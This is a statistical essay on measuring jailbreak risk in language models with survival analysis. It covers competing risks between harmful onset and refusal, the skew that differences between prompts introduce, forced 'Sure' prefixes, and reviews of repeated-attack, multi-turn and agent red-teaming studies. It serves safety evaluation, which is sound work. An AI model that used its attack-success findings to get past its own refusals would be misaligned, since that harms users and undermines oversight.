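The 41% is also the 41 harmful replies divided by 100. *Design aspects of COVID‐19 treatment trials* shows that the Aalen-Johansen estimate reduces to a plain fraction when everyone is observed to the same point. For a test with one length limit, ASR is therefore already a correct cumulative incidence if the judge catches every harmful reply. The full Aalen-Johansen formula is necessary when limits differ or something interrupts replies at random.

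Another weakness of the Kaplan-Meier figure is that it depends on when the refusals finished. If every refusal had finished at the start of its band instead of the end, the 16 onsets in the second band would have come from 56 replies instead of 80, and the later risk sets would have shrunk in the same way. The Kaplan-Meier estimate of harm would have risen to 66.0%, while the cumulative incidence would have stayed at 41%.

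The estimated hazard of onset, $d_j/n_j$, is the same whether the analyst calls a refused reply censored or refused, because the reply leaves the risk set in both cases. The error arises only if the analyst converts this hazard into a probability without using the hazard of refusal.

The definition of hazard does need one clarification, though. If a refused reply never turns harmful, its $T$ is infinite, and the condition $T\ge t$ is still true of it at every later position. Read literally, $\Pr(T=t\mid T\ge t)$ would keep refused replies in the denominator forever. Statisticians call that version the subdistribution hazard. In the third band it is 4 out of 64 instead of 4 out of 40, and in the fourth it is 1 out of 60 instead of 1 out of 10. Multiplying the survival factors gives

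$$0.8\times0.8\times\tfrac{60}{64}\times\tfrac{59}{60}=0.59$$

so it recovers the correct 41%. But it mixes the replies that the model is still writing with those that it finished long ago. To describe how risky the next token is, the risk set should contain only open replies, which gives the cause-specific hazard. Published curves should state which of the two they show.

### The question that 48.2% answers

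For the invented data, the Kaplan-Meier figure estimates what share of replies would turn harmful by token 300 in the hypothetical case where no refusal could end a reply. This holds only if the replies that refused would otherwise have turned harmful at the same rate as those that carried on. Kaplan and Meier wrote of estimating each kind of event "in the absence of the others", and Young and colleagues call the result the risk under elimination of competing events.

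The second condition matters most, and the data cannot show that it holds. The answer to the hypothetical question could be anywhere from 41%, if none of the 54 refused replies would ever have turned harmful, to 95%, if all of them would have. Kaplan and Meier point out that a list of times and outcomes always fits some model in which the two kinds of event are independent, and also many models in which they are not, so more replies wouldn't show which kind of model is right.

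The condition is doubtful here. A model 40 tokens into a refusal is writing a different kind of text from one 40 tokens into an answer, and the second is probably much closer to harm.

In medicine, researchers often can't pursue the question further. *Censoring, Competing Events, and Multistate Models* (Gorfine and Nevo, 2026) argues that a world without the competing event is often impossible to imagine or scientifically uninformative. With an open-weight language model, however, a researcher can create such a world by blocking the end-of-response token, then let every refusal run to token 300 and count how many turn harmful. This would measure the proportion directly, whereas the 48.2% figure relies on a rate taken from other replies. The result would describe a model under an unusual constraint, but some attacks impose constraints of this kind.

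The 41% figure is the right one for a claim about what users receive from the model as it stands. It depends on both hazards, so two models can have the same hazard of onset at every position and still differ in ASR. In the invented data, the cumulative incidence would have stopped at 36% if all the open replies had finished refusing at token 50, and would have reached 48.2% if none had ever refused. Gorfine and Nevo point out that a treatment can likewise change the risk of one event solely by changing how often the other occurs. Safety training could lower ASR in this way by making refusals finish sooner, without changing the hazard of onset at any position.

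The invented Kaplan-Meier curve levels off near 52%, but this plateau is based on ten replies and does not show that about half of the replies were immune to harm from the start. Statisticians have "cure models" built on the idea that some subjects are immune. In *No cure for cure models* (2026), Putter and Andersen object that these models rely on a plateau in the part of the curve where data may be sparse. They prefer to estimate the cumulative incidence of each event over the period observed.

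### CRATER: right, wrong and unfinished answers

The closest worked example of this approach for language models concerns mathematics instead of safety. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) aims to predict whether a model will solve a problem within a given number of tokens. Its method, CRATER, treats correct and incorrect final answers as competing events and censors replies that reach the limit first.

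The study used 2,787 competition problems from the MATH dataset and ten open-weight model configurations from the Qwen and Gemma families. Each configuration answered each problem ten times, which gave 278,700 replies. Replies were limited to 4,096 tokens, and 3.42% reached the limit. One problem is to find the least odd prime factor of $2019^8+1$, which is 97. Qwen3-8B found it in 1,478 tokens on one run. On another, it made an arithmetic error and answered 353 after 3,032 tokens. On a third, it was still testing primes when it reached the limit.

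CRATER fits both hazards by maximum likelihood, meaning that it looks for the hazards under which the observed records are most probable. If reply $i$ has recorded length $t_i$, and $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the hazards of finishing correctly and incorrectly, the likelihood is

$$L=\prod_i h_1(t_i)^{c_i}\;h_2(t_i)^{w_i}\;\exp\left(-\int_0^{t_i}\bigl[h_1(u)+h_2(u)\bigr]\,du\right)$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 for a correct answer, $w_i$ is 1 for a wrong one, and each is 0 otherwise. Every reply contributes the exponential factor, which is the probability that the reply lasted to its recorded length without either ending. A finished reply also contributes the hazard of the ending it reached. A censored reply contributes only the exponential factor, so it counts only as evidence that the model was still writing at token 4,096. Each hazard depends on features of the question, the model configuration and the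 position.

The fitted hazard of a correct answer rose early and then declined for every configuration. Replies that were still unfinished at late token positions reached a correct answer at a lower rate, although the total number of correct answers kept growing. The hazard of a wrong answer followed different patterns in different models.

It helps to count wrong answers and unfinished replies separately, because models with similar accuracy can fail in different ways. On the 1,387 questions that Jiang and colleagues held back for evaluation, Qwen3-14B answered correctly 87.3% of the time and Qwen3.5-9B 88.2%. Qwen3-14B gave 1,625 wrong answers and left 130 replies unfinished, while Qwen3.5-9B gave 285 wrong answers and left 1,350 unfinished. A higher limit on reply length might help Qwen3.5-9B a good deal, but could do little for Qwen3-14B.

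Letting the hazard vary by position improved the predictions, but less than including information about the question did. The average squared error of the predicted probabilities was 0.0910 for the full model, 0.0939 with hazards that did not vary by position, and 0.0973 without information about the question. Jiang and colleagues then used the predictions to choose a model and a token limit for each question. This cut the average cost by 53% compared with always using the strongest model, while the share of correct answers fell from 97.3% to 96.4%. The saving is only weak evidence that predicting when a reply will finish is useful, because the prices were hypothetical and most of the choices kept the full token limit.

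Their results on repeated attempts bear more directly on attacks, where the chance of success over many tries is just as easy to overstate. At 512 tokens, putting CRATER's probability for a single attempt into the formula $1-(1-p)^k$ gave a 90.1% chance that at least one of ten attempts would succeed, but the observed rate was 51.4%. Correcting for errors in the single-attempt predictions and for remaining differences between questions lowered the prediction to 52.1%.

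### From wrong answers to harmful ones

An analyst can adapt the scheme for safety by replacing its two endings with harmful onset and completed refusal, and keeping the length limit as censoring. In discrete time, a reply that turns harmful at $t$ contributes $U(t-1)\,h(t)$ to the likelihood, a refusal completed at $t$ contributes $U(t-1)\,g(t)$, and a reply stopped by the limit contributes $U(300)$. Replies that end harmlessly without refusing also need a category. The analyst can treat them as a third event or group them with refusals as "safe endings", and the cumulative incidence of harm is the same either way.

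Jiang and colleagues' warning about accuracy among finished replies also applies here. In the invented data, the harmful share of replies with a known outcome is 100% at token 10, 60% at token 50 and 43% at token 300. The share falls only because harm appears earlier than refusals can finish.

Other parts of the scheme don't transfer so easily. Both of CRATER's events end the reply, so a reply can have only one of them. Harmful onset doesn't end the reply, so a model can give instructions and then refuse. Young and colleagues call events like these semi-competing, because one rules out the other but not the reverse. An analysis of harm can ignore whatever follows the onset, but an analysis of refusal that did so would miss every refusal that comes after harm.

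A refusal also takes time to complete. It may begin at token 1 and finish at token 40, and the model can still reverse it before then, so the reply has to stay in the risk set until the refusal is complete. This is why the invented data has no completed refusals in the first ten tokens, even though many of the 80 replies still open at that point may have started with "I cannot". The hazard of 0.56% per token in the second band is an average over replies partway through a refusal and replies partway through an answer.

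A multi-state model can separate them, with states for replies that have not refused, refusals under way, harm, and safe endings. Aalen and Johansen's method covers models like this. The model gives the hazard of a reply turning harmful *after* a refusal has begun, which is the quantity of interest for replies that refuse and then comply. In the basic model, that hazard depends only on the current position and state, but how long ago the refusal began probably matters too.

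The onset of harm is also harder to measure than the events in CRATER. CRATER's times are exact token counts, and a program compares each final answer with the reference solution. Judges identify the onset of harm, but they disagree and sometimes check only every 50 tokens. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended tasks would need a clear criterion for success and a reliable way to assess it.

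Finally, CRATER's curves have the wrong shape for the start of a reply. Jiang and colleagues treat token counts as nearly continuous, which is reasonable when the shortest reply has 74 tokens. Their fitted hazards start at zero and can rise and fall at most once before token 128. But harmful onset may have a large spike at token 1, as it does in Lenin and colleagues' training data. A safer design gives each of the first 20 or so tokens its own hazard and uses bands or a smooth curve after that. In discrete time, both hazards also appear in the factor $1-h(t)-g(t)$. As *Discrete-time Competing-Risks Regression with or without Penalization* (2023) points out, the likelihood then no longer splits into a separate part for each event, so a model that links hazards to prompt features takes longer to fit.

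## Why a pooled hazard curve can mislead

Researchers usually pool replies to many prompts into one hazard curve. At each position, the curve averages over the replies still at risk, and the mix of prompts among them changes from one position to the next. The curve can therefore fall steeply even if each prompt's risk is constant across positions.

Suppose a test uses two kinds of prompt in equal numbers. The hazard per block of text is always 50% for the first kind, which breaks the model easily, and always 5% for the second. To keep the arithmetic simple, no reply ends in a refusal. With 2,000 replies of each kind, the expected counts are:

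| Block | At risk, easily broken prompts | At risk, resistant prompts | Onsets | Pooled hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,100 | 27.5% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,900 | 595 | 20.5% |
| 3 | 500 | 1,805 | 340 | 14.8% |
| 4 | 250 | 1,715 | 211 | 10.7% |

The pooled hazard falls by more than half even though no reply has become safer. Replies to the easily broken prompts turn harmful and drop out of the risk set, so their share of it falls from half in the first block to 13% in the fourth. The pooled hazard will keep falling towards 5% as more of them drop out.

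Demographers encountered this problem when studying death rates. In *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality*, Vaupel, Manton and Stallard (1979) developed life tables for populations whose members differ in how long they are likely to live, and concluded that methods that ignore these differences underestimate how fast individuals age. Statisticians call such unobserved differences in risk *frailty*.

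Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, give a two-group example much like the one above. Released prisoners reoffend at a falling rate over time, but this could happen even if the risk stayed constant within each of two groups, those who had reformed and those who had not. They also show that if one group's hazard rises steadily and the other group is immune, the pooled hazard can rise and then fall. A hump in a curve of harmful onset therefore does not necessarily mark a dangerous stretch of the reply.

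An improvement early in the reply can make later positions look worse. Suppose safety training halves both hazards in the first block, to 25% and 2.5%, and changes neither afterwards. More replies to the easily broken prompts reach the second block, where the pooled hazard rises from 20.5% to 24.6%. The share of replies that are harmful by the end of that block still falls, from 42.4% to 34.9%. Vaupel and Yashin describe the same effect in medicine, where saving frail children can raise the death rate at older ages.

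Prompts differ widely in practice. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, analysed repeated attacks on 159 HarmBench prompts, counting attempts instead of tokens. Independent attempts on one prompt all have the same chance of success, so if the prompts were alike, the share of prompts not yet broken would shrink exponentially with each attempt. For most models it shrank far more slowly, because attacks on some prompts had very low success rates. The exception was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, for which the attack succeeded on every prompt within the permitted number of attempts.

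Repeated attempts at a prompt are independent, so the prompt's risk is the same on every attempt. Within a reply, the risk may change from one token position to the next, so a falling curve could come from selection, from a real drop in the risk for individual replies, or from both.

### Selection within a single prompt

Replies to the same prompt can also differ in risk, depending on how they open. *Adaptive Multi-Token Prediction* (Anand, Parwani and Cao, 2026) gives a small example, though it concerns drafting speed rather than safety. A low-compute drafting mechanism proposes several tokens at once, the main model checks them from left to right, and the system discards everything after the first rejection.

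In the example, half of the drafts begin with token *a* and half with token *b*. The check always accepts *a* but accepts *b* only half the time. It always accepts the second token after *a* and always rejects it after *b*. If every draft reached the second token, half would be rejected there. But of 100 drafts, only 75 reach it, 50 that begin with *a* and 25 that begin with *b*. The check rejects those 25, so the hazard is 25/75, or 1/3.

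The same thing can happen with a single harmful prompt when some replies open with "Sure" and others with "I cannot". If the "Sure" replies turn harmful early, the later risk set will consist mostly of "I cannot" replies, and the hazard for that prompt will fall.

### Separating prompts from positions

The most direct remedy is to sample many replies per prompt, estimate a hazard for each prompt or group of similar prompts, and average these hazards with fixed weights. In the two-group example, this gives 27.5% in every block. The analyst should form the groups from features of the prompts or from a separate batch of replies. Otherwise, a prompt whose replies turned harmful early by chance will be put in the "easily broken" group.

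This requires many samples per prompt, because only about six of 50 replies to an easily broken prompt would reach the fourth block. It also doesn't remove any selection among replies to the same prompt.

A random-effects model, or frailty model, needs fewer replies per prompt. It treats each prompt's risk as a draw from a distribution and estimates that distribution. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this for repeated attacks. They assumed the success rate per attempt follows a Beta distribution across prompts, and estimated its two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, from the number of successes on each prompt. In a simulation with 159 prompts, $\alpha=0.4$ and $\beta=4$, the estimates from 50 attempts per prompt were nearly as good as those from 1,000.

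If constant hazards per block followed the same distribution, the pooled hazard in block $j$ would be

$$\bar h(j)=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta+j-1}$$

With Feng and colleagues' simulated values, it would fall from 9.1% in the first block to 3.0% in the tenth.

With only one reply per prompt, a random-effects model can't distinguish differences between prompts from every reply becoming safer at the same rate. Both would produce hazards of 27.5%, 20.5% and 14.8%. Two replies per prompt would start to separate the explanations. If the prompts differed as in the example, both replies would turn harmful in the first block for 12.6% of prompts, compared with 7.6% if the prompts were all alike.

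Balan and Putter (2019), in *Nonproportional hazards and unobserved heterogeneity in clustered survival data*, studied how large such clusters need to be. They simulated data in which a risk factor's effect changed over time but the clusters did not differ in frailty. With small clusters, a standard test often detected frailty anyway. False positives became less common as cluster size increased to ten, the largest size they tried.

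Clustering also widens the error bars. Suppose a test has ten prompts, drawn at random from the two kinds, and ten replies to each. Treating the 100 replies as independent gives the first-block hazard of 27.5% a standard error of 4.5 percentage points, but the correct figure is 8.1. Sampling more replies to the same ten prompts could not bring it below 7.1, because the estimate would still depend on which prompts were drawn.

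To account for this, the analyst can draw prompts at random with replacement, keep all the replies to each one, recompute the curve, and repeat this perhaps 1,000 times. The spread of the curves gives the error bars, which will be rough with only ten prompts. Resampling does not correct for selection, because selection affects every resampled curve.

### The Cox model and attacks on the first tokens

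To compare replies with and without an attack, an analyst might turn to the Cox model, the standard regression for survival data. With $x=1$ under attack and $x=0$ otherwise, it sets

$$h(t\mid x)=h_0(t)\,e^{\beta x}$$

The baseline hazard $h_0(t)$ can have any shape. The attack multiplies it by $e^{\beta}$, the hazard ratio, and this ratio has to be the same at every position. That is the proportional-hazards assumption. (The $\beta$ here is unrelated to the Beta distribution's parameter.)

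An attack that acts only on the first tokens violates the Cox model's assumption that the hazard ratio is constant. Suppose the ratio is 5 over the first ten tokens and 1 afterwards. Fitting a Cox model gives a single value in between, which depends on the length limit because a longer limit adds onsets from positions where the ratio is 1. If the opening also influences the later text, the ratio may settle above 1, but there is no reason for it to stay at 5.

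Even if the analyst lets $\beta$ vary with position, a falling hazard ratio doesn't prove that the attack's effect weakens. Suppose the hazards without an attack are 25% and 2.5% per block for the two kinds of prompt, and the attack doubles both in every block. The pooled hazard ratio is 2.0 in the first block, 1.67 in the second and 1.36 in the third. It falls because the attack removes the high-hazard prompts from the risk set faster, so low-hazard prompts make up a larger share of those remaining than they would without the attack.

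Random assignment to attack or no attack doesn't prevent this, because it balances the groups only at the start. In *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice*, Dumas and Stensrud (2025) show the same drift in a hypothetical cancer trial where the treatment halved the hazard in both subgroups throughout. They recommend comparing survival curves, which don't condition on having survived so far. For replies that can end in a refusal, the equivalent is to compare the cumulative incidence of harm at fixed positions.

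### Natural and forced prefixes

The hazard at position $k$ is observational and describes only the replies that reached $k$ on their own, which are a selected group. To measure the recovery curve $r(k)$, the experimenter intervenes by fixing the first $k$ tokens for every prompt, including prompts on which the model would almost never have written them.

The mix of prompts can change the result even when the opening is the same. Suppose 900 of 1,000 prompts are blatantly dangerous and 100 are borderline. The model opens with "Sure" on 1% of the dangerous prompts and 50% of the borderline ones, which gives 9 and 50 replies. After that opening, it refuses 40% of the time on dangerous prompts and 5% of the time on borderline ones. Among the 59 replies that open with "Sure" naturally, about 10% end in a refusal. If the experimenter forces "Sure" on all 1,000 prompts, 36.5% do, even though the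 model's refusal rate after "Sure" is the same for each kind of prompt as before.

In most experiments the text differs as well. The forced prefix often comes from another model, as in Qi and colleagues' work. It may also contain harmful content, whereas a reply in the risk set for onset by definition contains none.

The recovery curve is therefore not a survival function. A survival function can never rise, because a reply that has turned harmful stays harmful. But each point on a recovery curve comes from a fresh set of continuations, so $r(k)$ could rise if the forced text became so blatant that the model began to refuse it. The curve isn't a hazard either, because it counts refusals at any position after $k$, not just at one.

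Suppose instead that the experimenter took the first $k$ tokens of *all* the model's own replies, resampled the rest, and counted a refusal anywhere in the reply. The average refusal rate would equal the model's ordinary refusal rate for every $k$, because this only splits the original sampling into two steps. A falling recovery curve therefore depends on the experimenter's choice of harmful prefixes. It shows how the model responds to them, but estimating the risk in ordinary use also requires knowing how often the model writes such prefixes.

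### The argument that errors compound

A popular argument holds that language models must fail on long outputs because their errors compound. Its best-known advocate is Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, let $e$ be the probability that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct ones. An answer of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability

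$$P(\text{correct})=(1-e)^n$$

He concluded that such models "cannot be made factual, non-toxic, etc." without a major redesign. If $e$ is 0.1%, a 1,000-token answer is correct only 37% of the time.

Applied to safety, this is a survival function with the same hazard $e$ at every position. Multiplying the factors $1-h(j)$ is valid for any hazards, so the strong assumption is that every $h(j)$ equals the same constant. LeCun acknowledges part of this in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, where he calls the independence of errors "a very strong assumption".

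The hazard probably differs between prompts. LeCun says in the interview that fine-tuning could cover perhaps 80% of the questions people ask, but that a prompt unlike anything in training can still break the model. Such differences always make the average survival at least as high as the formula predicts from the average hazard. In the two-group example, a constant hazard of 27.5% would leave 4% of replies harmless after ten blocks, but the true figure is 30%. The higher average comes from the prompts that are harder to break, and almost every reply to the easily broken ones still fails.

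The hazard probably varies by position too. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, propose that a few key tokens carry most of the risk:

$$P(\text{correct})\approx(1-e_{\text{key}})^{k}\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

Here $k$ is the number of key tokens, and $e_{\text{non}}$ is the much lower error rate of the other tokens. If a 1,000-token answer had a 1% error rate at each of ten key tokens and no risk elsewhere, it would be correct 90% of the time. With a 1% error rate at every token, it would be correct only 0.004% of the time.

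Arbuzov and colleagues cite studies in which roughly 5% to 10% of tokens depended on distant context, but they acknowledge that nobody has yet measured the model's three quantities together on one benchmark. They also argue that compounding errors could not explain why a majority vote over several answers improves accuracy. This argument is weaker, because voting can help even if errors compound within each answer, as long as the wrong answers differ from one another and the right ones agree.

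The hazard could also rise. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) reports that errors accumulate when a language model continues its own text. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches a model in which each earlier error left in the text raises the chance of another, so the failure probability grows as $\bar q(1+c)^{t-1}$. The paper presents this as an intuition and does not fit it to data. If the model held for harmful content, $(1-e)^n$ with $e$ measured early in the reply would be too high.

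Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, questions the further assumption that a model can never recover from an error. He proposes testing the formula against a two-state model, in which a reply that goes off track has some chance of returning at each step. If a reply leaves the track with probability 1% per token and returns with probability 9%, it will be on track about 90% of the time, however long it gets. He has not reported results.

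Recovery matters less for harmful onset than for a mathematical proof. A model can fix a wrong step in a proof before it gives its answer, but refusing after the first harmful token doesn't undo the onset. The model can still recover from an agreeable opening if it refuses before that token.

The formula also leaves out replies that end safely. If harm and completed refusal have constant hazards $h$ and $g$, the share of replies that ever turn harmful is $h/(h+g)$. With $h$ at 0.1% per token and $g$ at 2%, that share is 4.8%, even with no length limit.

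## Survival analysis of language-model failures so far

Several research groups have estimated hazards and survival curves for language models, but they have mostly measured time in units larger than a token, such as conversation turns, repeated attempts at one request, or the steps of an agent (a model that carries out a task through a series of actions). Searches on 6 December 2026 found no study that fits a Kaplan-Meier or cumulative incidence curve to the first unsafe token of a reply. The existing work still shows which methods suit such data and which mistakes are easy to make.

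### Conversation turns

The most detailed turn-level study examines wrong answers rather than harmful ones. In *Time-to-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) asked nine models 700 questions from 39 academic subjects and kept the conversations that began with a correct answer. They then challenged the answer up to eight times, with follow-ups such as "Are you sure?" or a claim that most people disagree. The event is the first wrong answer, and a conversation that stays correct for all eight rounds is right-censored. The data cover 36,951 turns.

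The researchers mainly wanted to know whether shifts in what the user writes raise the risk of failure. To measure a shift, they converted each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated the distance between the embeddings of consecutive prompts. Abrupt drift is the latest of these distances, and cumulative drift is their sum so far.

In a Cox model, abrupt drift raised the hazard sharply, with a hazard ratio of about 4.7 for GPT-4o, while cumulative drift lowered it. But abrupt drift violated the proportional-hazards assumption (p = 0.032 in the basic model and 0.021 in a larger one), so the ratio of 4.7 is an average of an effect that changes from turn to turn. Cumulative drift showed no clear violation.

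An accelerated failure time model avoids that assumption. Instead of multiplying the hazard, each factor stretches or shrinks the time to the event:

$$\log T = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$$

Here $\mu$ depends on drift and the other factors, $\varepsilon$ is random, and $\sigma$ sets the amount of randomness. In this model, abrupt drift cut GPT-4o's expected time to failure to about 15% of what it would otherwise be, while cumulative drift multiplied expected time to failure by 1.4 to 2.6, depending on the language model. The study also fitted a random survival forest, which averages many decision trees and assumes no particular shape for the hazard.

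All three methods ranked conversations by risk about equally well. The basic Cox model put 86.1% of comparable pairs in the right order, the best accelerated models 87.4% and the forest 84.5%. The methods differed more in how accurately they predicted survival probabilities, with an average squared error of 0.344 for the basic Cox model, about 0.18 for the accelerated models and 0.190 for the forest.

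Those errors may be unreliable. One accelerated model has an error of 0.000 in the eighth round, which would mean it predicted the final outcomes almost perfectly. Its inputs include summaries of drift over each conversation, which may have leaked information about how long the conversation lasted. Alternatively, the scoring may have counted every conversation as over by round eight.

The protective effect of cumulative drift is doubtful for a similar reason. Every turn adds to the total, so a conversation that lasts eight turns accumulates more drift than one that fails at turn two. An accelerated model fitted to these totals would link high drift to long survival even if drift had no effect. The Cox model avoids this problem by comparing conversations at the same turn, but selection could still bias it, because conversations that have already survived large shifts are probably more robust.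 Li, Krishnan and Padman take the agreement between the two models as evidence that the effect is genuine, but both models could be wrong for different reasons. They also report that the quarter of conversations with the most cumulative drift had a median survival of only 4.2 turns, compared with at least 7.8 in the low-risk group. Abrupt shifts within the high-drift group might explain its shorter survival, but the comparison gives little support for a protective effect.

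The finding on abrupt drift is limited because the follow-ups come from eight fixed templates, so the distance between two prompts depends largely on which template follows which. A large jump may raise the risk because the next template applies more pressure, rather than because the wording has changed a lot.

Two other studies count time in turns to analyze safety failures. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) trains models that take both images and text, and counts a failure at the first turn with a safety score below 2 on a scale from −3 to 3. It censors dialogues with no such turn after ten turns. The Kaplan-Meier curves of the trained models stayed above those of the base models, which fell below 50% on some test sets.

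*TAF-MED* (2026) estimates hazards, though it doesn't use the term. It uses three-turn conversations in which users say they intend to treat themselves, and reports the probability of unsafe guidance at turn two after a safe first reply, and at turn three after two safe replies. Some replies are labeled "leaky" rather than safe or unsafe, so these two probabilities miss conversations that go from safe to leaky to unsafe.

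### Repeated attempts

Some survival analyses measure time in attempts: a researcher sends the same prompt repeatedly until the model gives a harmful reply. If each attempt starts a new conversation, a prompt's hazard $p$ stays constant across attempts, so any change in the hazard pooled over prompts comes from differences between prompts.

In *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, Topol (2026) sent 60 HarmBench prompts to three small models, up to ten times each. Another language model judged the replies, and Topol treated prompts as censored if they had not produced a harmful reply by the tenth attempt.

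| Model | Survived 5 attempts | Survived 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 57% | 48% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 92% | 90% |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 97% | 93% |

In a log-rank test, which compares whole survival curves, Phi-3 Mini differed clearly from Llama and Qwen (p < 0.0001), which did not differ clearly from each other (p = 0.48). The judge is a weak point because it agreed with human labels in only 76.5% of 749 test cases.

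Phi-3 Mini's hazard fell over the ten attempts. According to the survival figures, 43% of prompts broke the model in the first five attempts, but only 16% of the remaining prompts did so in the next five. Topol says the model's safeguards weaken during the early attempts, and suggests resetting the conversation then. But the protocol appears to start each attempt in a new conversation, which would leave nothing to reset. The hazard falls because the prompts that break the model most easily drop out first, as in the two-group example earlier.

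Ten attempts reveal little about a prompt that produces an unsafe reply once in a million generations. Almost every record for such a prompt is censored at ten, and a classifier trained on these records may treat the prompt as safe. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, therefore don't try to estimate $T$, which here is the number of generations up to and including the first unsafe one. They look for a lower bound $L(X)$ for each prompt $X$, such that across new prompts

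$$\Pr\bigl(T \ge L(X)\bigr) \ge 0.9$$

A lower bound on $T$ is easier to check than $T$ itself because the check can end before a failure occurs. For a prompt with $p = 0.001$, the first unsafe reply takes 1,000 generations on average. The highest bound that holds with 90% probability is 106, and 105 generations are enough to see whether a failure comes before it.

Their method is a form of conformal calibration, which uses held-back data to adjust a model's predictions until they are right at a chosen rate:

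1. A model learns from one set of prompts to predict quantiles of $T$. For each level $\tau$, it predicts the number of generations before which a failure would occur with probability $\tau$.
2. For a second set of prompts, the researchers decide how many replies to sample before they see any. Each prompt gets either enough generations to test its predicted bound, up to a cap, or none at all. The choice is random, with a known probability $\pi$ that the prompt is sampled.
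3. They estimate how often failures came before the predicted bound at each level. A prompt with a one-in-four chance of being sampled counts four times, to stand in for similar prompts that were skipped.
4. They use the highest level at which this error rate, and the rate at every lower level, is at most 10%.

Researchers design the censoring here, whereas medical researchers usually have to accept whatever censoring occurs. Davidov and colleagues chose the probabilities $\pi$ to minimise the average weight, $1/\pi$, within a fixed budget, because large weights make the estimates noisy. The resulting $\pi$ is proportional to one over the square root of the number of generations required, up to a maximum of 1. A prompt that needs four times as many generations is sampled half as often. The researchers can't extend the sampling after a suspicious reply, because censoring would then depend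 on the outcome.

They tested the method on 99,442 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset for measuring toxic completions. Llama 3.2 1B generated about 30 million completions in all, and a classifier labelled each one as toxic or not. The calibrated bounds held for close to 90% of test prompts at every budget tried, while the uncalibrated predictions were too cautious.

The formal guarantee is looser than that result. It subtracts a correction from the 90%:

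$$\sqrt{\frac{2\gamma^2+5}{n}\,\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of calibration prompts, $\gamma$ is the largest possible weight, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With the experiment's roughly 19,900 calibration prompts and $\delta = 0.1$, the correction is about 3 percentage points if every prompt is sampled, and about 15 points if some prompts have only a one-in-ten chance of being sampled.

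The 90% is also an average over all prompts, so a safety team can't pick out the prompts with the highest bounds and assume that 90% of those bounds hold, though this is probably how it would most like to use them. The guarantee can fail if users' prompts change after calibration, and the classifier's mistakes carry over into the bounds.

### Agents

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapts the marshmallow test, in which a child can have one sweet now or two later. At each of 20 steps, an agent either waits or claims the smaller reward, which ends the run. The study treats the claim as the event and runs that last all 20 steps as censored. It covers 84,540 runs with eight models and varies conditions such as the agent's assigned persona.

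In total, 6.2% of agents claimed at the first step, and 82.4% never claimed. Because fewer than half of the agents claimed, the median time to a claim is known only to lie beyond the last step. A median of the failures alone is misleading. For example, Topol reports a median of two attempts for Llama 3.2, but this covers only the six prompts that made the model fail and leaves out the 54 that never did.

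The restricted mean survival time is a better summary. It is the area under the survival curve up to a chosen limit $L$:

$$\mathrm{RMST}(L)=\sum_{t=0}^{L-1}S(t)$$

The restricted mean equals the average time to the event, counting a run with no event by step $L$ as $L$. Bogdanov and colleagues report 16.47 steps. Over 20 full steps, the mean would be at least about 16.5, because the survival curve never falls below 82.4%. The reported figure makes sense if the area under the curve covers the 19 intervals between steps 0 and 19, which is how the paper numbers them. A restricted mean therefore needs to be reported with its limit and starting point.

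To compare conditions, they fitted a discrete-time logistic model of the hazard:

$$\ln\frac{h(t)}{1-h(t)}=\alpha_t+\beta^{\top}x$$

Each step has its own intercept $\alpha_t$, so the baseline hazard can take any shape, including a spike at the first step. The conditions $x$ shift the log-odds by the same amount at every step. The odds of claiming were 8.65 times as high with a child persona as with an adult persona. If an adult's hazard at some step were 1%, a child's would be about 8%. Requiring the agent to question itself first raised the odds by 10%, and seeing what other agents did made no clear difference.

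The hazard curves were nearly flat for GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and had both an early and a late peak for Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral Small. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek 3.1 tended to claim early. These claims are hard to call failures, though, because the rules given to the agents allowed them to claim at any time.

*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 176 prompts based on 44 harmful tasks. It measures time by the number of strategies an automated adversary has tried. Each strategy can last up to ten turns, so the unit is closer to an attempt than to a step. The event is the first strategy that gets the agent through every stage of the task, and observation stops after ten strategies.

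They summarise each agent with a measure related to the restricted mean. They take the share of prompts that have succeeded so far at each strategy from the first to the tenth, and add up the ten shares. Suppose half the prompts eventually succeed against each of two agents, always on the first strategy for one and always on the tenth for the other. The attack success rate is 50% for both, but the totals are 5 and 0.5. Among the five agents tested, Qwen3-Next had the highest total and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the lowest.

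For three of the agents, they also compared English with six other languages in a Cox model stratified by intent. Each harmful task has its own baseline hazard, so easy tasks can't distort the comparison between languages. Five of the 18 hazard ratios had 95% intervals that excluded 1; chance alone would produce about one such interval. Gemini 3 Flash was easier to break in French, Ukrainian and Urdu than in English. Qwen3-Next was harder to break in Hindi and Telugu, with an interval of 0.44 to 0.74 for Telugu.

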